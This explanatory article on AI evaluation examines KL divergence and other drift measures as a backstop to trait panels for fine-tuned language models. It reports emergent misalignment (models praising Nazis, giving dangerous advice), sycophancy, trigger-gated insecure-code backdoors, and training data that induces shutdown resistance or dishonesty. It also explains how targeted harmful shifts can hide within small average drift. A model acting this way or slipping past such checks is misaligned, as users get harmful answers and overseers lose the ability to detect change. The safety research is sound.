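# Overall drift measures as a backstop for fixed trait panels in fine-tuned language models

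## What a fixed trait panel can miss

Fine-tuning trains a finished language model further on a much smaller set of examples so that it does a particular job better. A hospital might fine-tune a general model to look for diagnostic markers in scans. To predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), a language model uses billions of numerical weights to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Fine-tuning adjusts these weights to make the example answers more probable. The reference model is the model as it was just before fine-tuning, and published papers often call it the base model.

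Many fine-tunes use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights fixed and adds a small separate update. If a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W₀, the fine-tuned layer computes W₀x + BAx, usually with a scaling factor on the added term. Training changes only the thin matrices B and A. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, W₀ holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 update holds about 131,000, less than one per cent as many.

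A model also has character, meaning stable tendencies that show across many topics, such as how honest it is, how readily it flatters, and how willing it is to help someone do harm. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this disposition. A developer who fine-tunes a model on customer-service dialogues does not normally intend to change its character, but the same weights produce both the character and the service answers, so changing them to improve the answers can also change the character.

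### How a trait panel works

The usual safeguard is a trait panel. An evaluator fixes a list of traits, builds a test for each, runs the tests on the reference model and the fine-tuned model, and compares the results. To test whether a model accepts human oversight, Kaplan wrote 30 questions and paraphrased each six ways, which gives 180 prompts. In each reply, the model accepts being stopped or modified, accepts on conditions, or refuses. Only unconditional acceptance counts as aligned.

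Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, did this on a larger scale, with 213 publicly shared fine-tunes and 1,523 prompts in 13 safety categories. A second language model, acting as judge, gave each reply a score from 1 to 5 for how far it complied with a harmful request. Writing e_c for the mean score in category c, the shift is

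Δe_c = e_c(fine-tuned model) − e_c(reference model),

so a positive value means that the fine-tuned model has become more compliant with harmful requests of that kind.

The lists vary a good deal. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) uses three traits: evil, sycophantic (too eager to please) and hallucinatory (prone to making things up). Longer lists cost more to run, and Yoshida and colleagues describe safety benchmarking as costly, incomplete and burdensome to repeat for each new fine-tune. Their own panel is incomplete because all 13 categories measure compliance with harmful requests. A model that had only become more sycophantic would probably score about the same as before.

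In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o markedly sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the model's behaviour tests had generally looked good, but none of the pre-release evaluations tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Even without a test for the change, some expert testers noticed it and reported that the model felt "slightly off".

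Any sensible trait panel would include sycophancy, but training can also cause changes that such a panel would leave out. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality. No drop in a test score had revealed it. The habit was mostly harmless, but it is hard to imagine an evaluator writing a test for it in advance.

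### Emergent misalignment

The most serious evidence against fixed lists comes from emergent misalignment, broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful examples. Jan Betley and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI discovered it by accident. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw, and nothing in the data marked the code as insecure. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that the model wrote insecure code, but also praised Nazis, suggested electrocution as a cure for boredom, and recommended antifreeze muffins to a user who was tired of her husband.

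Such answers made up 20% of replies on a selected set of questions and 5.9% on a larger set, so the measured rate depended on the choice of questions. The reference model almost never gave them. Neither did a control model fine-tuned on the same prompts with secure code, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*.

The insecure-code model refused when the researchers asked it for a napalm recipe, but it gave alarming answers to innocuous questions. Many safety panels are made up of harmful requests. Such a panel might have missed the problem with this model, or at least understated how much the model had changed.

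Fine-tuning on bad medical advice causes more misalignment than fine-tuning on insecure code. The research post *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* reports that after training on 6,000 examples of such advice, a model gave misaligned answers to general questions around 40% of the time. The type of misalignment also differs. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of GPT-4o and found that models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control or violations of privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice more often gave users harmful recommendations. A panel built around one of these failures could easily underestimate the other.

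Even a well-informed evaluator may not be able to draw up the right list of traits beforehand. Before publishing, Betley and colleagues asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be. The Decoder reports that the researchers rated the actual results "highly surprising", especially the mentions of Hitler and the anti-human statements. A later conference paper, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, states that the surveyed experts failed to predict the finding.

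*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to think that an unexpected side effect of fine-tuning is not just bad luck. Ye and colleagues used an automated search to collect 6,575 small fine-tuning datasets that read like ordinary training data but bring out an unrelated behaviour, such as resisting shutdown or acting distressed. They then showed a sample of the datasets to machine-learning researchers and asked them to pick the side effect from a list of eight. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, where guessing would have scored 50% (chance is that high because many of the datasets induce several of the eight behaviours). An evaluator writing a trait panel has to think of the possible side effects without being given such a list.

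The result is weakened by the fact that the datasets are synthetic and many of their effects are modest. A frontier language model also did much better than the humans, at 86%, which suggests that evaluators might use such models to lengthen their lists. But much of that score came from answering "resisting shutdown", which two thirds of the sampled datasets happened to induce. Ye and colleagues also cite a real case, in which a business-skills dataset used to train Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 turned out, after release, to have made the model more dishonest.

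### Same score, different profile

Most studies of emergent misalignment use the eight open-ended questions from Betley and colleagues and report the share of misaligned answers as a single rate. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) checked how much that rate leaves out. Their benchmark, EMERGE, tests eight behaviours separately: abusive content, anti-human sentiment, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy. It has 3,202 test items and excludes items from the subject area of the fine-tuning data, so a model trained on bad medical advice is not scored on medical questions.

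For each behaviour b, EMERGE compares the rate r_b before and after fine-tuning and divides the change by the room that was left for it to rise:

Δ_b = (r_b(fine-tuned) − r_b(reference)) / (1 − r_b(reference)).

A rise from 0.60 to 0.72 thus counts as 0.30, because 0.12 is three tenths of the remaining 0.40.

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets, which gave 104 fine-tuned models and 1,317 pairs with identical scores on the eight standard questions. In 68% of those pairs, the two models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. The largest gap within each pair had a median of 0.28, four times what resampling the test items alone would produce. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code gave a score of 0.00 on the standard questions but shifted discrimination by 0.18. Fine-tuning on misaligned maths answers also gave a score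 of 0.00 but shifted deception by 0.31.

The deception figures need some care because reference models already scored between 0.46 and 0.70 on that behaviour, so the division enlarges modest changes. Deception also accounts for most of the largest disagreements, and each model had only one training run. Even so, these limitations seem unlikely to explain the general pattern. The standard rate followed the overall size of the change fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.84 against the average shift, but was much less informative about which behaviours had shifted.

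EMERGE is a better panel than eight questions, but Domingues and colleagues say that its eight behaviours are not meant to cover every form of misalignment.

### Measuring the distance instead

A drift measure is instead a single number for how far the fine-tuned model is from the reference model, computed without naming any trait. An evaluator can compute it from the models' outputs, activations or weights. For outputs, the evaluator gives both models the same text and compares the probabilities they assign to the next token, usually with KL divergence. For activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes between prompt and output), the evaluator can subtract one model's from the other's, or compare how the two models arrange the same set of inputs. For weights, the evaluator can subtract one set from the other and measure the size of the difference.

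Drift measures based on outputs or activations depend on the prompts the evaluator chooses, so both can miss a change that those prompts do not bring out. Weight distance needs no prompts, but it is the measure least directly related to anything a user would notice. Measuring activations or weights also requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators of closed models lack.

Overall drift can serve as a backstop to a fixed panel because measuring it doesn't require anyone to guess in advance which traits will change. Two models with identical weights produce identical probabilities when given the same prompt and settings. Any change that fine-tuning makes to a model's character, whether or not the panel covers it, must therefore come with some change in the weights and, on some prompts, in the outputs.

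Some evidence suggests that a model's internals can change before its answers do. When Wang and colleagues mixed 5% bad data into otherwise sound training sets, an internal feature linked to toxic characters was already clearly more active, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Kaplan studied a model that reasons before answering. As the share of harmful medical advice in its training grew, its internal readings moved steadily, but its answers stayed level with those of a model trained on correct advice until the harmful share passed three quarters. With reasoning switched off, the answers shifted too. Both results are encouraging for the backstop, but only indirectly, because both teams measured directions they had already tied to particular traits, whereas an overall drift measure is not guided by any trait.

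There is a further difficulty. Every fine-tune changes the weights, harmless ones included, so a drift number above zero tells an evaluator nothing. Its size has to carry the information, and that requires two separate claims to hold:

- Every change of character produces a large drift number. Where this fails, the check misses dangerous models, and the share it misses is its false negative rate.
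- A large drift number usually means a change of character. Where this fails, the check flags safe models, and the share it flags is its false positive rate.

Large drift and a change in character can each occur without the other. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) cast doubt on the idea that large drift means changed character in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They fine-tuned four open models on dangerous advice about extreme sports. As a matched benign control, they fine-tuned fresh copies on harmless answers to the same prompts with the same settings. For the Llama model, the harmless version drifted 72% as far as the dangerous one. Yet across all four models, the harmless versions gave misaligned answers at most 0.46% of the time, compared with 7.4% to 26.4% for the dangerous ones. These distances were measured along seven trait directions,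 so they are only a rough substitute for a trait-free measure. A plain activation distance, tested on other datasets, missed about a quarter of the dangerous checkpoints.

A model's character can change without large overall drift. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* describes a model trained on bad medical advice with a penalty for departing from the reference model's output on other subjects. The model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but no misaligned answers to the general questions. Its KL divergence from the reference model was about half that of the broadly misaligned version, even on medical questions.

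| | Character unchanged | Character changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Small drift** | Most fine-tunes on school maths problems (Nghiem and colleagues) | A model that gives bad advice on medicine only (*Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*) |
| **Large drift** | A Llama model trained on harmless sports advice (Nghiem and colleagues) | A model trained on bad medical advice without the penalty, and misaligned on general questions too (*Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*) |

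"Small" and "large" are relative here, and which one describes a model's change can depend on the measure. The medicine-only model had a smaller KL divergence than the broadly misaligned version, but the weight update that best fitted its training data was typically larger. Its change might therefore not count as small by weight distance.

The medicine-only model, whose character changed with little drift, took deliberate effort to make. When the researchers removed the penalty and kept training, it reverted to broad misalignment. This suggests that ordinary training on harmful data tends towards the larger change, which is some reassurance to anyone relying on drift. But Betley and colleagues also trained models to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, and The Decoder reports that those models behaved normally without it. Training them required a different dataset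 but no penalty. An evaluator who did not know the trigger could run the whole panel, measure drift on the same prompts, and see little wrong in either.

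## KL divergence from the reference model

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is the usual way to compare two models' outputs. Many developers already compute it during training. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), most systems that train models on human preferences use a KL penalty to keep the model from drifting too far from its starting point.

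### From one token to a whole response

Write P for the reference model and Q for the fine-tuned model. Given a prompt x and the part of the response written so far, y₍<t₎, each model assigns a probability to every token v in the vocabulary. The KL divergence at that position is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ_v P(v | x, y₍<t₎) · ln [ P(v | x, y₍<t₎) / Q(v | x, y₍<t₎) ].

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The value is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

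Suppose only three tokens are possible. The reference model gives "yes" 0.7, "no" 0.2 and "maybe" 0.1, and the fine-tuned model gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Then "yes" contributes 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.236, "no" contributes 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4) = −0.139, and "maybe" contributes nothing. The KL divergence is the sum of these terms, 0.097 nats, which is never negative even though individual terms can be.

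The KL divergence between whole responses has the same form, except that the sum runs over every response the models could write. There are infinitely many of these, so, as Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, point out, nobody can expect to compute it exactly. The chain rule gives a way round this. A model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for each token in turn, so the logarithm of the ratio between the two models is a sum:

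ln [ P(y | x) / Q(y | x) ] = Σ_t ln [ P(y_t | x, y₍<t₎) / Q(y_t | x, y₍<t₎) ].

Now average both sides over responses sampled from P. The left side becomes the KL per response. On the right, hold the earlier tokens fixed and average over the next token first. Each term then becomes the per-token KL at that position, and averaging over the earlier tokens gives

KL per response = Σ_t E[ KL per token at position t ], with the earlier tokens sampled from P.

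*Sparse but Critical* (2026) proves this as a lemma for responses of limited length. Amini and colleagues use a version for responses of any length. In their version, both models are certain to write nothing after a response ends, so later positions add zero to the divergence.

Under the rule, an average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 3 nats over a 300-token response. Published KL figures may be per token or per response, and a value is hard to interpret without knowing which.

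### Forward and reverse KL

KL divergence is not symmetric. Forward KL, KL(P‖Q), averages over the reference model's outputs, while reverse KL, KL(Q‖P), averages over the fine-tuned model's. In the three-token example, the reverse value is 0.109 nats, close to the forward value of 0.097.

The gap is much wider when a behaviour is almost new. Suppose the reference model praises a dictator in one response in a million and the fine-tuned model does so in one in a hundred, with nothing else changed. Reverse KL is 0.082 nats and forward KL is 0.010. Reverse KL weights the new behaviour by its rate in the fine-tuned model, whereas forward KL gives it almost no weight and comes mainly from everything else becoming 1% less likely. If fine-tuning had instead cut a behaviour from one in a hundred to one in a million, the two values would swap.

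Lambert describes the same difference from the training side. A reverse KL penalty is large when the new model puts a lot of probability where the reference model put little, while a forward KL penalty is large when the new model puts little probability on something the reference model would often have written. Reverse KL is therefore the better choice for detecting harmful behaviour that the reference model hardly ever showed, and forward KL is better for detecting that the model has stopped refusing dangerous requests. An evaluator may be worried about both, so there is a good case for reporting both measures.

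### Computing it

The evaluator first chooses the prompts, and the KL value depends on that choice. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, studied models that learn a series of tasks. The usual KL penalty covers only prompts from the task the model is currently learning, while the forgetting happens on earlier tasks. KL on the new prompts can stand in for KL on the old ones only if the two sets are similar, so a low KL value in a training log is weak evidence about how the model behaves on other prompts.

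Small formatting details can change the measured KL divergence. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) measured KL from the base model only at the first token of the response, using the opening messages of 256 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges between users and ChatGPT. The mean was 2.44 nats for models trained by ordinary supervised fine-tuning and 1.35 for models trained to make their failures easier to forecast. For these figures, overlong prompts were shortened by removing text from the start. Removing text from the end instead cut off the closing part of the chat format in 30 prompts, and the means fell to 2.01 and 1.02.

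The choice of position matters here too. At that first token, the base model opened a block of private reasoning with probability 0.999, so a large KL value mostly means that the fine-tuned model often starts some other way. It does not show how the rest of the response differs. When the models wrote full responses to 16 ordinary prompts, the forecastable models answered normally on 14 to 16 and the base model on 15. The models from supervised fine-tuning answered normally on only 0 to 9, although their KL was less than twice that of the forecastable models.

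By the chain rule, the evaluator needs responses from the reference model to compute forward KL and responses from the fine-tuned model to compute reverse KL. Scoring a fixed set of human-written answers is convenient and will still show some difference between the models, but the total will not be the KL per response in either direction.

The evaluator then runs both models on the same prompt and response, without generating new text, and records each model's next-token probabilities at each position. Both models use the same chat format and the same sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is. If the sampling settings remove unlikely tokens, a token can have zero probability under one model but not the other, which can make the KL value infinite.

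The evaluator can then compute KL in one of two ways. The first is to sum over the whole vocabulary at each position, which gives the exact per-token KL there, then add up the positions and average over responses and prompts. The second is to estimate KL using only the probabilities of the tokens that appear in the response. Lambert's example code does this by adding up the log-probabilities of those tokens under each model and subtracting one total from the other.

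### Estimating KL from samples

The common estimators come from Schulman's 2020 blog post *Approximating KL Divergence*. For reverse KL, they use samples from the fine-tuned model and the ratio r, which is the reference model's probability for a sample divided by the fine-tuned model's. Schulman tested three estimators on pairs of normal distributions whose true KL was known. The table gives the standard deviation of each estimator's single-sample estimate as a multiple of the true KL.

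| Estimator | Formula | True KL 0.005 | True KL 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −ln r | 20 times, no bias | 2 times, no bias |
| k2 | ½(ln r)² | 1.42 times, 0.2% bias | 1.73 times, 25% bias |
| k3 | (r − 1) − ln r | 1.42 times, no bias | 1.7 times, no bias |

The k1 estimator applies the definition of KL to one sample. It is correct on average, but about half of the samples are negative when the distributions are close, and an average over too few samples can also be negative. The k2 estimator is never negative and is accurate for small differences, but its bias grows as the models move apart. Schulman derived k3 by adding r − 1 to k1. The added term averages to zero, so it doesn't change the expected value, and it tends to offset k1's fluctuations.

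k1 is very noisy relative to the KL when the KL is small, which is a serious problem for a drift check. In Schulman's bell-curve setting, the standard deviation of k1 is √(2/KL) times the true KL, or 100 times at 0.0002 nats. An evaluator who wanted a standard error of 10% of the true KL would need about a million samples with k1, but only around 200 with k3.

Amini and colleagues found that k3 can vary much more than k1 on a real language model. They took a version of GPT-2 that wrote film reviews, fine-tuned it to write positive ones, and sampled 4,000 continuations for each of 512 prompts. With one sample per prompt, k1 gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, and k3 gave 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54.

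Rare samples caused the problem. Occasionally the fine-tuned model wrote a negative review, which the reference model was far more likely to write, and r became enormous. For a whole response, r is the product of one ratio per token, so it can reach extremes that do not arise with two overlapping bell curves. Amini and colleagues show that the variance has no upper limit for some prompts, and they attribute the low average to numerical instability.

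Their own method samples responses but sums over the whole vocabulary at each position. This technique, called Rao-Blackwellization, replaces the randomness of which token came next with the exact average over all possible next tokens. The resulting estimate is unbiased, never negative, and never more variable than k1. In the film-review test it gave 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.11, roughly the precision k1 would reach with twice as many samples. It adds only modest computation because a model computes the full distribution anyway before it picks a token, so an evaluator who can run both models has little reason to use another estimator.

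Evaluators who rely on a developer's training logs may not have that option, and should ask how the developer calculated the figure. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that k2 pushes a model in the right direction during training even though its value is wrong, so a sensible training set-up can still log a misleading number. The source of the samples also matters. The documentation for PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that k3 is unbiased only for tokens sampled from the right model, and that on any other text it estimates neither forward nor reverse KL. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) discusses a common case of this problem, in which the samples come from a slightly older copy of the model being trained.

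### What a small KL value guarantees

A small enough KL value limits how much any behaviour can have changed, including behaviours nobody thought to test.

Pick any behaviour that a response either shows or does not show, such as flattering the user. Let b be the share of responses that show it under the reference model and a the share under the fine-tuned model. *ThinkSafe* (2026) splits the KL divergence into three parts:

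KL(Q‖P) = [ a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) ] + a · KL(within responses that show it) + (1 − a) · KL(within responses that do not).

The part in square brackets is the two-outcome KL, which depends only on how often the behaviour occurs. The other parts compare the models' wording within each group of responses. They cannot be negative, so the total is at least as large as the two-outcome KL.

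Now let a move away from b. The two-outcome KL starts at zero, and its slope with respect to a is the integral of 1/(u(1 − u)) from b to a. Since u(1 − u) is never more than one quarter, the slope is at least 4(a − b), and the two-outcome KL is at least 2(a − b)². (The case where a falls below b works the same way.) Rearranging gives Pinsker's inequality:

|a − b| ≤ √(KL/2).

The same bound holds for forward KL. For several prompts, the evaluator can put the mean KL per response into the formula to bound the change in the average rate. This works because the average of the square roots of a set of numbers is never more than the square root of the numbers' average. However, a change confined to a few prompts can have little effect on the average rate.

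A backstop should provide this kind of assurance, but it is very hard to obtain. To guarantee that no behaviour on those prompts has changed by as much as one percentage point, the KL per response must be below 2 × 0.01² = 0.0002 nats, which is less than one millionth of a nat per token for 300-token responses. At 2 nats or more per response, the bound reaches 100 percentage points and cannot rule out any change in behaviour. The film-review model is well above this threshold, at 6.76 nats.

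Luo and colleagues state the bound per token. If H is the maximum response length and D is the average KL per token, a score from 0 to 1 can change by at most √(HD/2). Including H makes it harder to mistakenly use a per-token KL in the formula for whole responses, an error that would make a model look much safer than it is.

Some papers give √(2·KL), which is twice as large. This constant is correct in *NeuronGuard* (2026), which bounds the sum of absolute differences between the two distributions. That sum counts each shift in probability twice, once where it leaves and once where it arrives. Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, use the same constant to limit the change in a score between 0 and 1, in a theorem linking KL to lost abilities. Their proof allows the score to change by twice the shift in probability, although it can change by no more than the shift itself. The theorem is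 true but weaker than it could be, and relying on it would require a KL below 0.00005 nats for the same one-point guarantee.

Pinsker's inequality is tightest for behaviours that occur about half the time, where u(1 − u) is close to one quarter. For rare behaviours it is far too loose, and the evaluator can use the two-outcome KL directly. A rise from 0.1% to 1.1% requires a reverse KL of at least 0.016 nats, so any value below that guarantees that no behaviour found in at most 0.1% of the reference model's responses has risen by a full percentage point. This limit is about 80 times the 0.0002 nats given by Pinsker's inequality, although 0.016 nats over a whole response is still a very small divergence.

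### How much harm fits inside a small KL value

The same formula shows how little KL a worrying change requires. Consider a harmful behaviour that rises from 0.1% of responses to 5%, close to the 5.9% that Betley and colleagues measured on their larger set of questions. With b = 0.001 and a = 0.05, the reverse KL must be at least

0.05 × ln(0.05/0.001) + 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.999) = 0.196 − 0.048 = 0.148 nats per response.

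For forward KL the two rates change places:

0.001 × ln(0.001/0.05) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.95) = −0.004 + 0.050 = 0.046 nats per response.

A model reaches these minimums if fine-tuning changes only how often it shows the behaviour and leaves the relative probabilities of responses within each group unchanged. Spread over 300 tokens, 0.148 nats is about 0.0005 nats per token, and 0.046 nats is about 0.00015. A training log that keeps three decimal places could therefore show a per-token KL of 0.000 despite a fifty-fold rise in harmful responses.

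Real fine-tuning also changes style, length and format, which all add to the same KL total. The forecastable models in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* had a mean KL of 1.35 nats at the first token alone, about nine times the 0.148 nats in this example, yet they still answered ordinary prompts normally. If such fine-tuning had also made 5% of responses harmful, their contribution to the KL could easily have been hard to distinguish from that of the harmless changes.

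Pinsker's inequality does not distinguish these cases. A reverse KL of 0.148 nats, on its own, shows only that no behaviour's frequency changed by more than 27 percentage points. For the film-review model's 6.76 nats, the two-outcome formula allows a behaviour to go from 0.1% of responses to about 99%, though nothing suggests that this happened.

### When only text is available

Computing KL requires probabilities from both models. Outside evaluators often have access to a fine-tuned model only through an API that takes a prompt and returns text. If the reference model's weights are public, evaluators can calculate the probability of that text under the reference model, but not under the fine-tuned one, so they can't compute the ratio of the two.

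Some services return log-probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) compared average log-probabilities over time, requesting one output token per query. Their test could detect a single step of fine-tuning, although these values fluctuate even when the model stays the same.

An evaluator who has only the text of the responses can run a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of responses could plausibly have come from the same distribution. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compared responses character by character and, with about ten samples for each of 25 prompts, had some success detecting compressed or watermarked versions of a model.

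In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) compared the model behind an API with a trusted local copy of the reference model, using only one API response per prompt. For each of 100 prompts, they also sampled 100 responses from the local copy. They scored every response by how unexpected its tokens were to the reference model, then ranked the API's response among the local ones. If the two models are the same, that rank is equally likely to fall anywhere from bottom to top. A standard statistical test checks whether the 100 ranks are spread evenly, and an uneven spread means the models differ.

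In the fine-tuning experiment, a Llama model and a Mistral model were trained on 500 examples with LoRA. One dataset contained ordinary instructions and the other contained harmful questions and answers. The test detected a change within the first pass through the data, or about 16 updates, for the harmless dataset as well as the harmful one. It was much less sensitive to some kinds of compression, and almost never detected when a service replaced the Gemma or Mistral model with an 8-bit version.

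*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces B3IT, a method that needs no local copy of the model. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token of the output. At a temperature of zero, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on a tied prompt it may alternate between the two. A tiny change to the weights breaks the tie, and one of them stops appearing. To find such prompts, the researchers sent short inputs three times each and kept those that produced more than one answer.

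In tests on nine open models, B3IT had a reported area under the ROC curve of 0.90 across all types of change, and 0.87 for models fine-tuned for a single step on a single example. This area is the chance that a detector gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is guessing. B3IT also found lasting changes in eight of 53 commercial services monitored for 23 days. In one case, the provider confirmed in its public changelog that it had replaced the model with a different one.

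This sensitivity helps catch unannounced updates, but it makes these tests poor measures of how far a model has drifted. Once a tie has broken, B3IT's signal on that prompt is close to its maximum, whether the model has had one training step or thousands. The rank-based test's p-value depends on the number of prompts as well as the size of the difference, so with enough prompts even a trivial change becomes statistically significant.

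The tests also don't identify the kind of change, and they sometimes detect a difference when the model has not changed at all. When Zhu and colleagues applied the older character-by-character test to a Mistral model on one commercial service, it detected a difference every time. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each response. After they restored it, the detection rate fell from 100% to 21%. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) likewise found large differences between copies of the same model running on different software.

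To learn from text how a model has changed, an evaluator has to test a named behaviour, preferably with a control. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) tested a Llama model fine-tuned on medical data by giving it 93 urgent medical scenarios, with and without a clause suggesting that the problem was probably serious, and counting how often it recommended urgent care. The researchers ran the same test on the original model and on a placebo, a copy fine-tuned on unrelated creative writing. The medical model failed to respond to the added clause, but so did the placebo, so the failure couldn't be attributed to the medical data specifically.

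## How a targeted shift disappears in an average

A KL figure for a fine-tuned model is normally a mean over a few hundred prompts, and a per-token figure is also averaged over every position in the responses. A targeted shift affects only a few kinds of prompt, a few tokens or a single trait. The mean can hide such a shift if few or none of the test prompts bring it out, or if few tokens are affected.

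### Few affected prompts

Suppose fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour on one prompt in 1,000, and the reverse KL on each affected prompt is 30 nats per response. This is a drastic change, because a typical response from the fine-tuned model is about ten trillion times less probable under the reference model than under the fine-tuned one. Yet the mean over all prompts is only 30/1,000 = 0.03 nats.

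Now suppose the same fine-tuning also made the model slightly more talkative, adding 0.01 nats of drift per token. That is 3 nats over a 300-token response, and it happens on every prompt. The harmless change therefore adds a hundred times as much to the mean as the dangerous one. The mean would be 3.03 nats with both changes and 3.00 with the style change alone.

In practice this difference would be smaller than the sampling error. If the KL from the style change varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1.5 nats, the mean over 500 prompts has a standard error of about 0.07. Reducing the error to 0.01, a third of the difference, would take 22,500 prompts.

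Pinsker's inequality does not rule out a large shift on a small share of prompts. If 0.1% of prompts are affected, a behaviour could go from never occurring to always occurring on them, and its average rate would rise by only 0.1 percentage points.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the general point in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They optimised language models against an imperfect score, using reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, and tracked KL from the starting model. Best-of-n sampling generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, at a KL of ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Reinforcement learning produced far more KL than best-of-n for a similar improvement, so they advise against using KL to compare different methods. They add that "extremely small but well targeted perturbations" could substantially change a model's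 behaviour with little KL, and that other changes could raise KL without affecting the score at all. They made these last two claims in their discussion and did not test them.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for an extreme case. If the reference model produces an output with probability q, and the new model produces it with a small probability α that is still much larger than q, the KL is roughly α ln(α/q). If the score being optimised is also heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not very rare, a model can reach any average score, however high, with a KL arbitrarily close to zero. It does this by producing an output with score t about c/t of the time, where c is a constant. This adds about c to the average, while the KL shrinks towards zero as t grows.

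The theorem is about reward, but the same mathematics would apply to harm. If harm has a heavy tail, meaning that the worst outputs are bad enough and not too improbable, a tiny mean KL does not limit the average harm. It is unclear whether harm has such a tail. Kwa and colleagues also prove that a small KL does limit the average when the tail is light, and the two reward models they examined looked mostly light-tailed.

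One of their examples shows that KL is good at registering text that is extremely improbable under the reference model. They searched for token strings that a reward model scored highly, and found one whose log-probability under a Llama chat model was about −1,340. A model that wrote this string 1% of the time would have a KL of 13 nats. A plausible harmful sentence is far more probable under the reference model, so it adds far less to the KL.

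### Few affected tokens

A change can also sit in a handful of positions within each response. Suppose the reference model opens its answer to a harmful request with a refusal 99% of the time and with "Sure" 1% of the time, and fine-tuning swaps the two figures. Suppose also that both models continue in the same way once the opening is there. The reverse KL at the first token is

0.99 × ln(0.99/0.01) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.99) = 4.50 nats,

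and it is zero at every later position. Over a 300-token response the mean is 0.015 nats per token, not much more than the 0.01 from a chattier style. Yet the model has gone from nearly always refusing to nearly always complying. KL per response is the better figure in this case because it keeps the whole 4.50 nats however long the response runs, although longer responses also pick up more drift from style.

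*Sparse but Critical* gives evidence that real training can concentrate its changes in a minority of token positions. The study compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that never exceeds ln 2. The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of token positions for one version and more than 98% for the other.

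The researchers then swapped tokens between the models. They had the original model answer problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and took the next token from the trained model only where the two disagreed strongly. With the trained version that had changed less, replacing about 38 tokens per response, under 4% of the total, raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, which matched the trained model. Putting about 29 of the original model's tokens into the trained model's answers brought accuracy back down to 8%. With the trained version that had changed more, it took 280 substitutions, or 7.8% of the tokens, to raise accuracy from 8% to over 44%. The substituted tokens mostly looked like reasonable choices to a human reader.

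These results concern mathematical ability, so they are only indirect evidence about character. They also depend on the type of training. Supervised fine-tuning, which most studies of emergent misalignment use, changed far more token positions in the same comparison. Its effects therefore probably depend less often on a few decisive tokens, but when they do, there is more harmless drift to obscure those tokens.

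### Prompts that miss the change

If one prompt in 1,000 is affected, a random test set of 500 prompts has a 39% chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰) of containing at least one affected prompt. In the other 61% of cases, the dangerous change has no effect on the mean, the maximum or any other statistic computed from the test set. Raising the chance of including an affected prompt to 95% requires about 3,000 prompts (ln 0.05 / ln 0.999).

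Even that calculation assumes the test prompts come from the same mix as the prompts users will send. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), which extrapolates from small test sets to the risks of large deployments, depends on the same assumption. It suggests building test sets from past usage or running a small beta test. That seems sensible for a general chat service but is harder for a model with a new purpose, which has no past usage.

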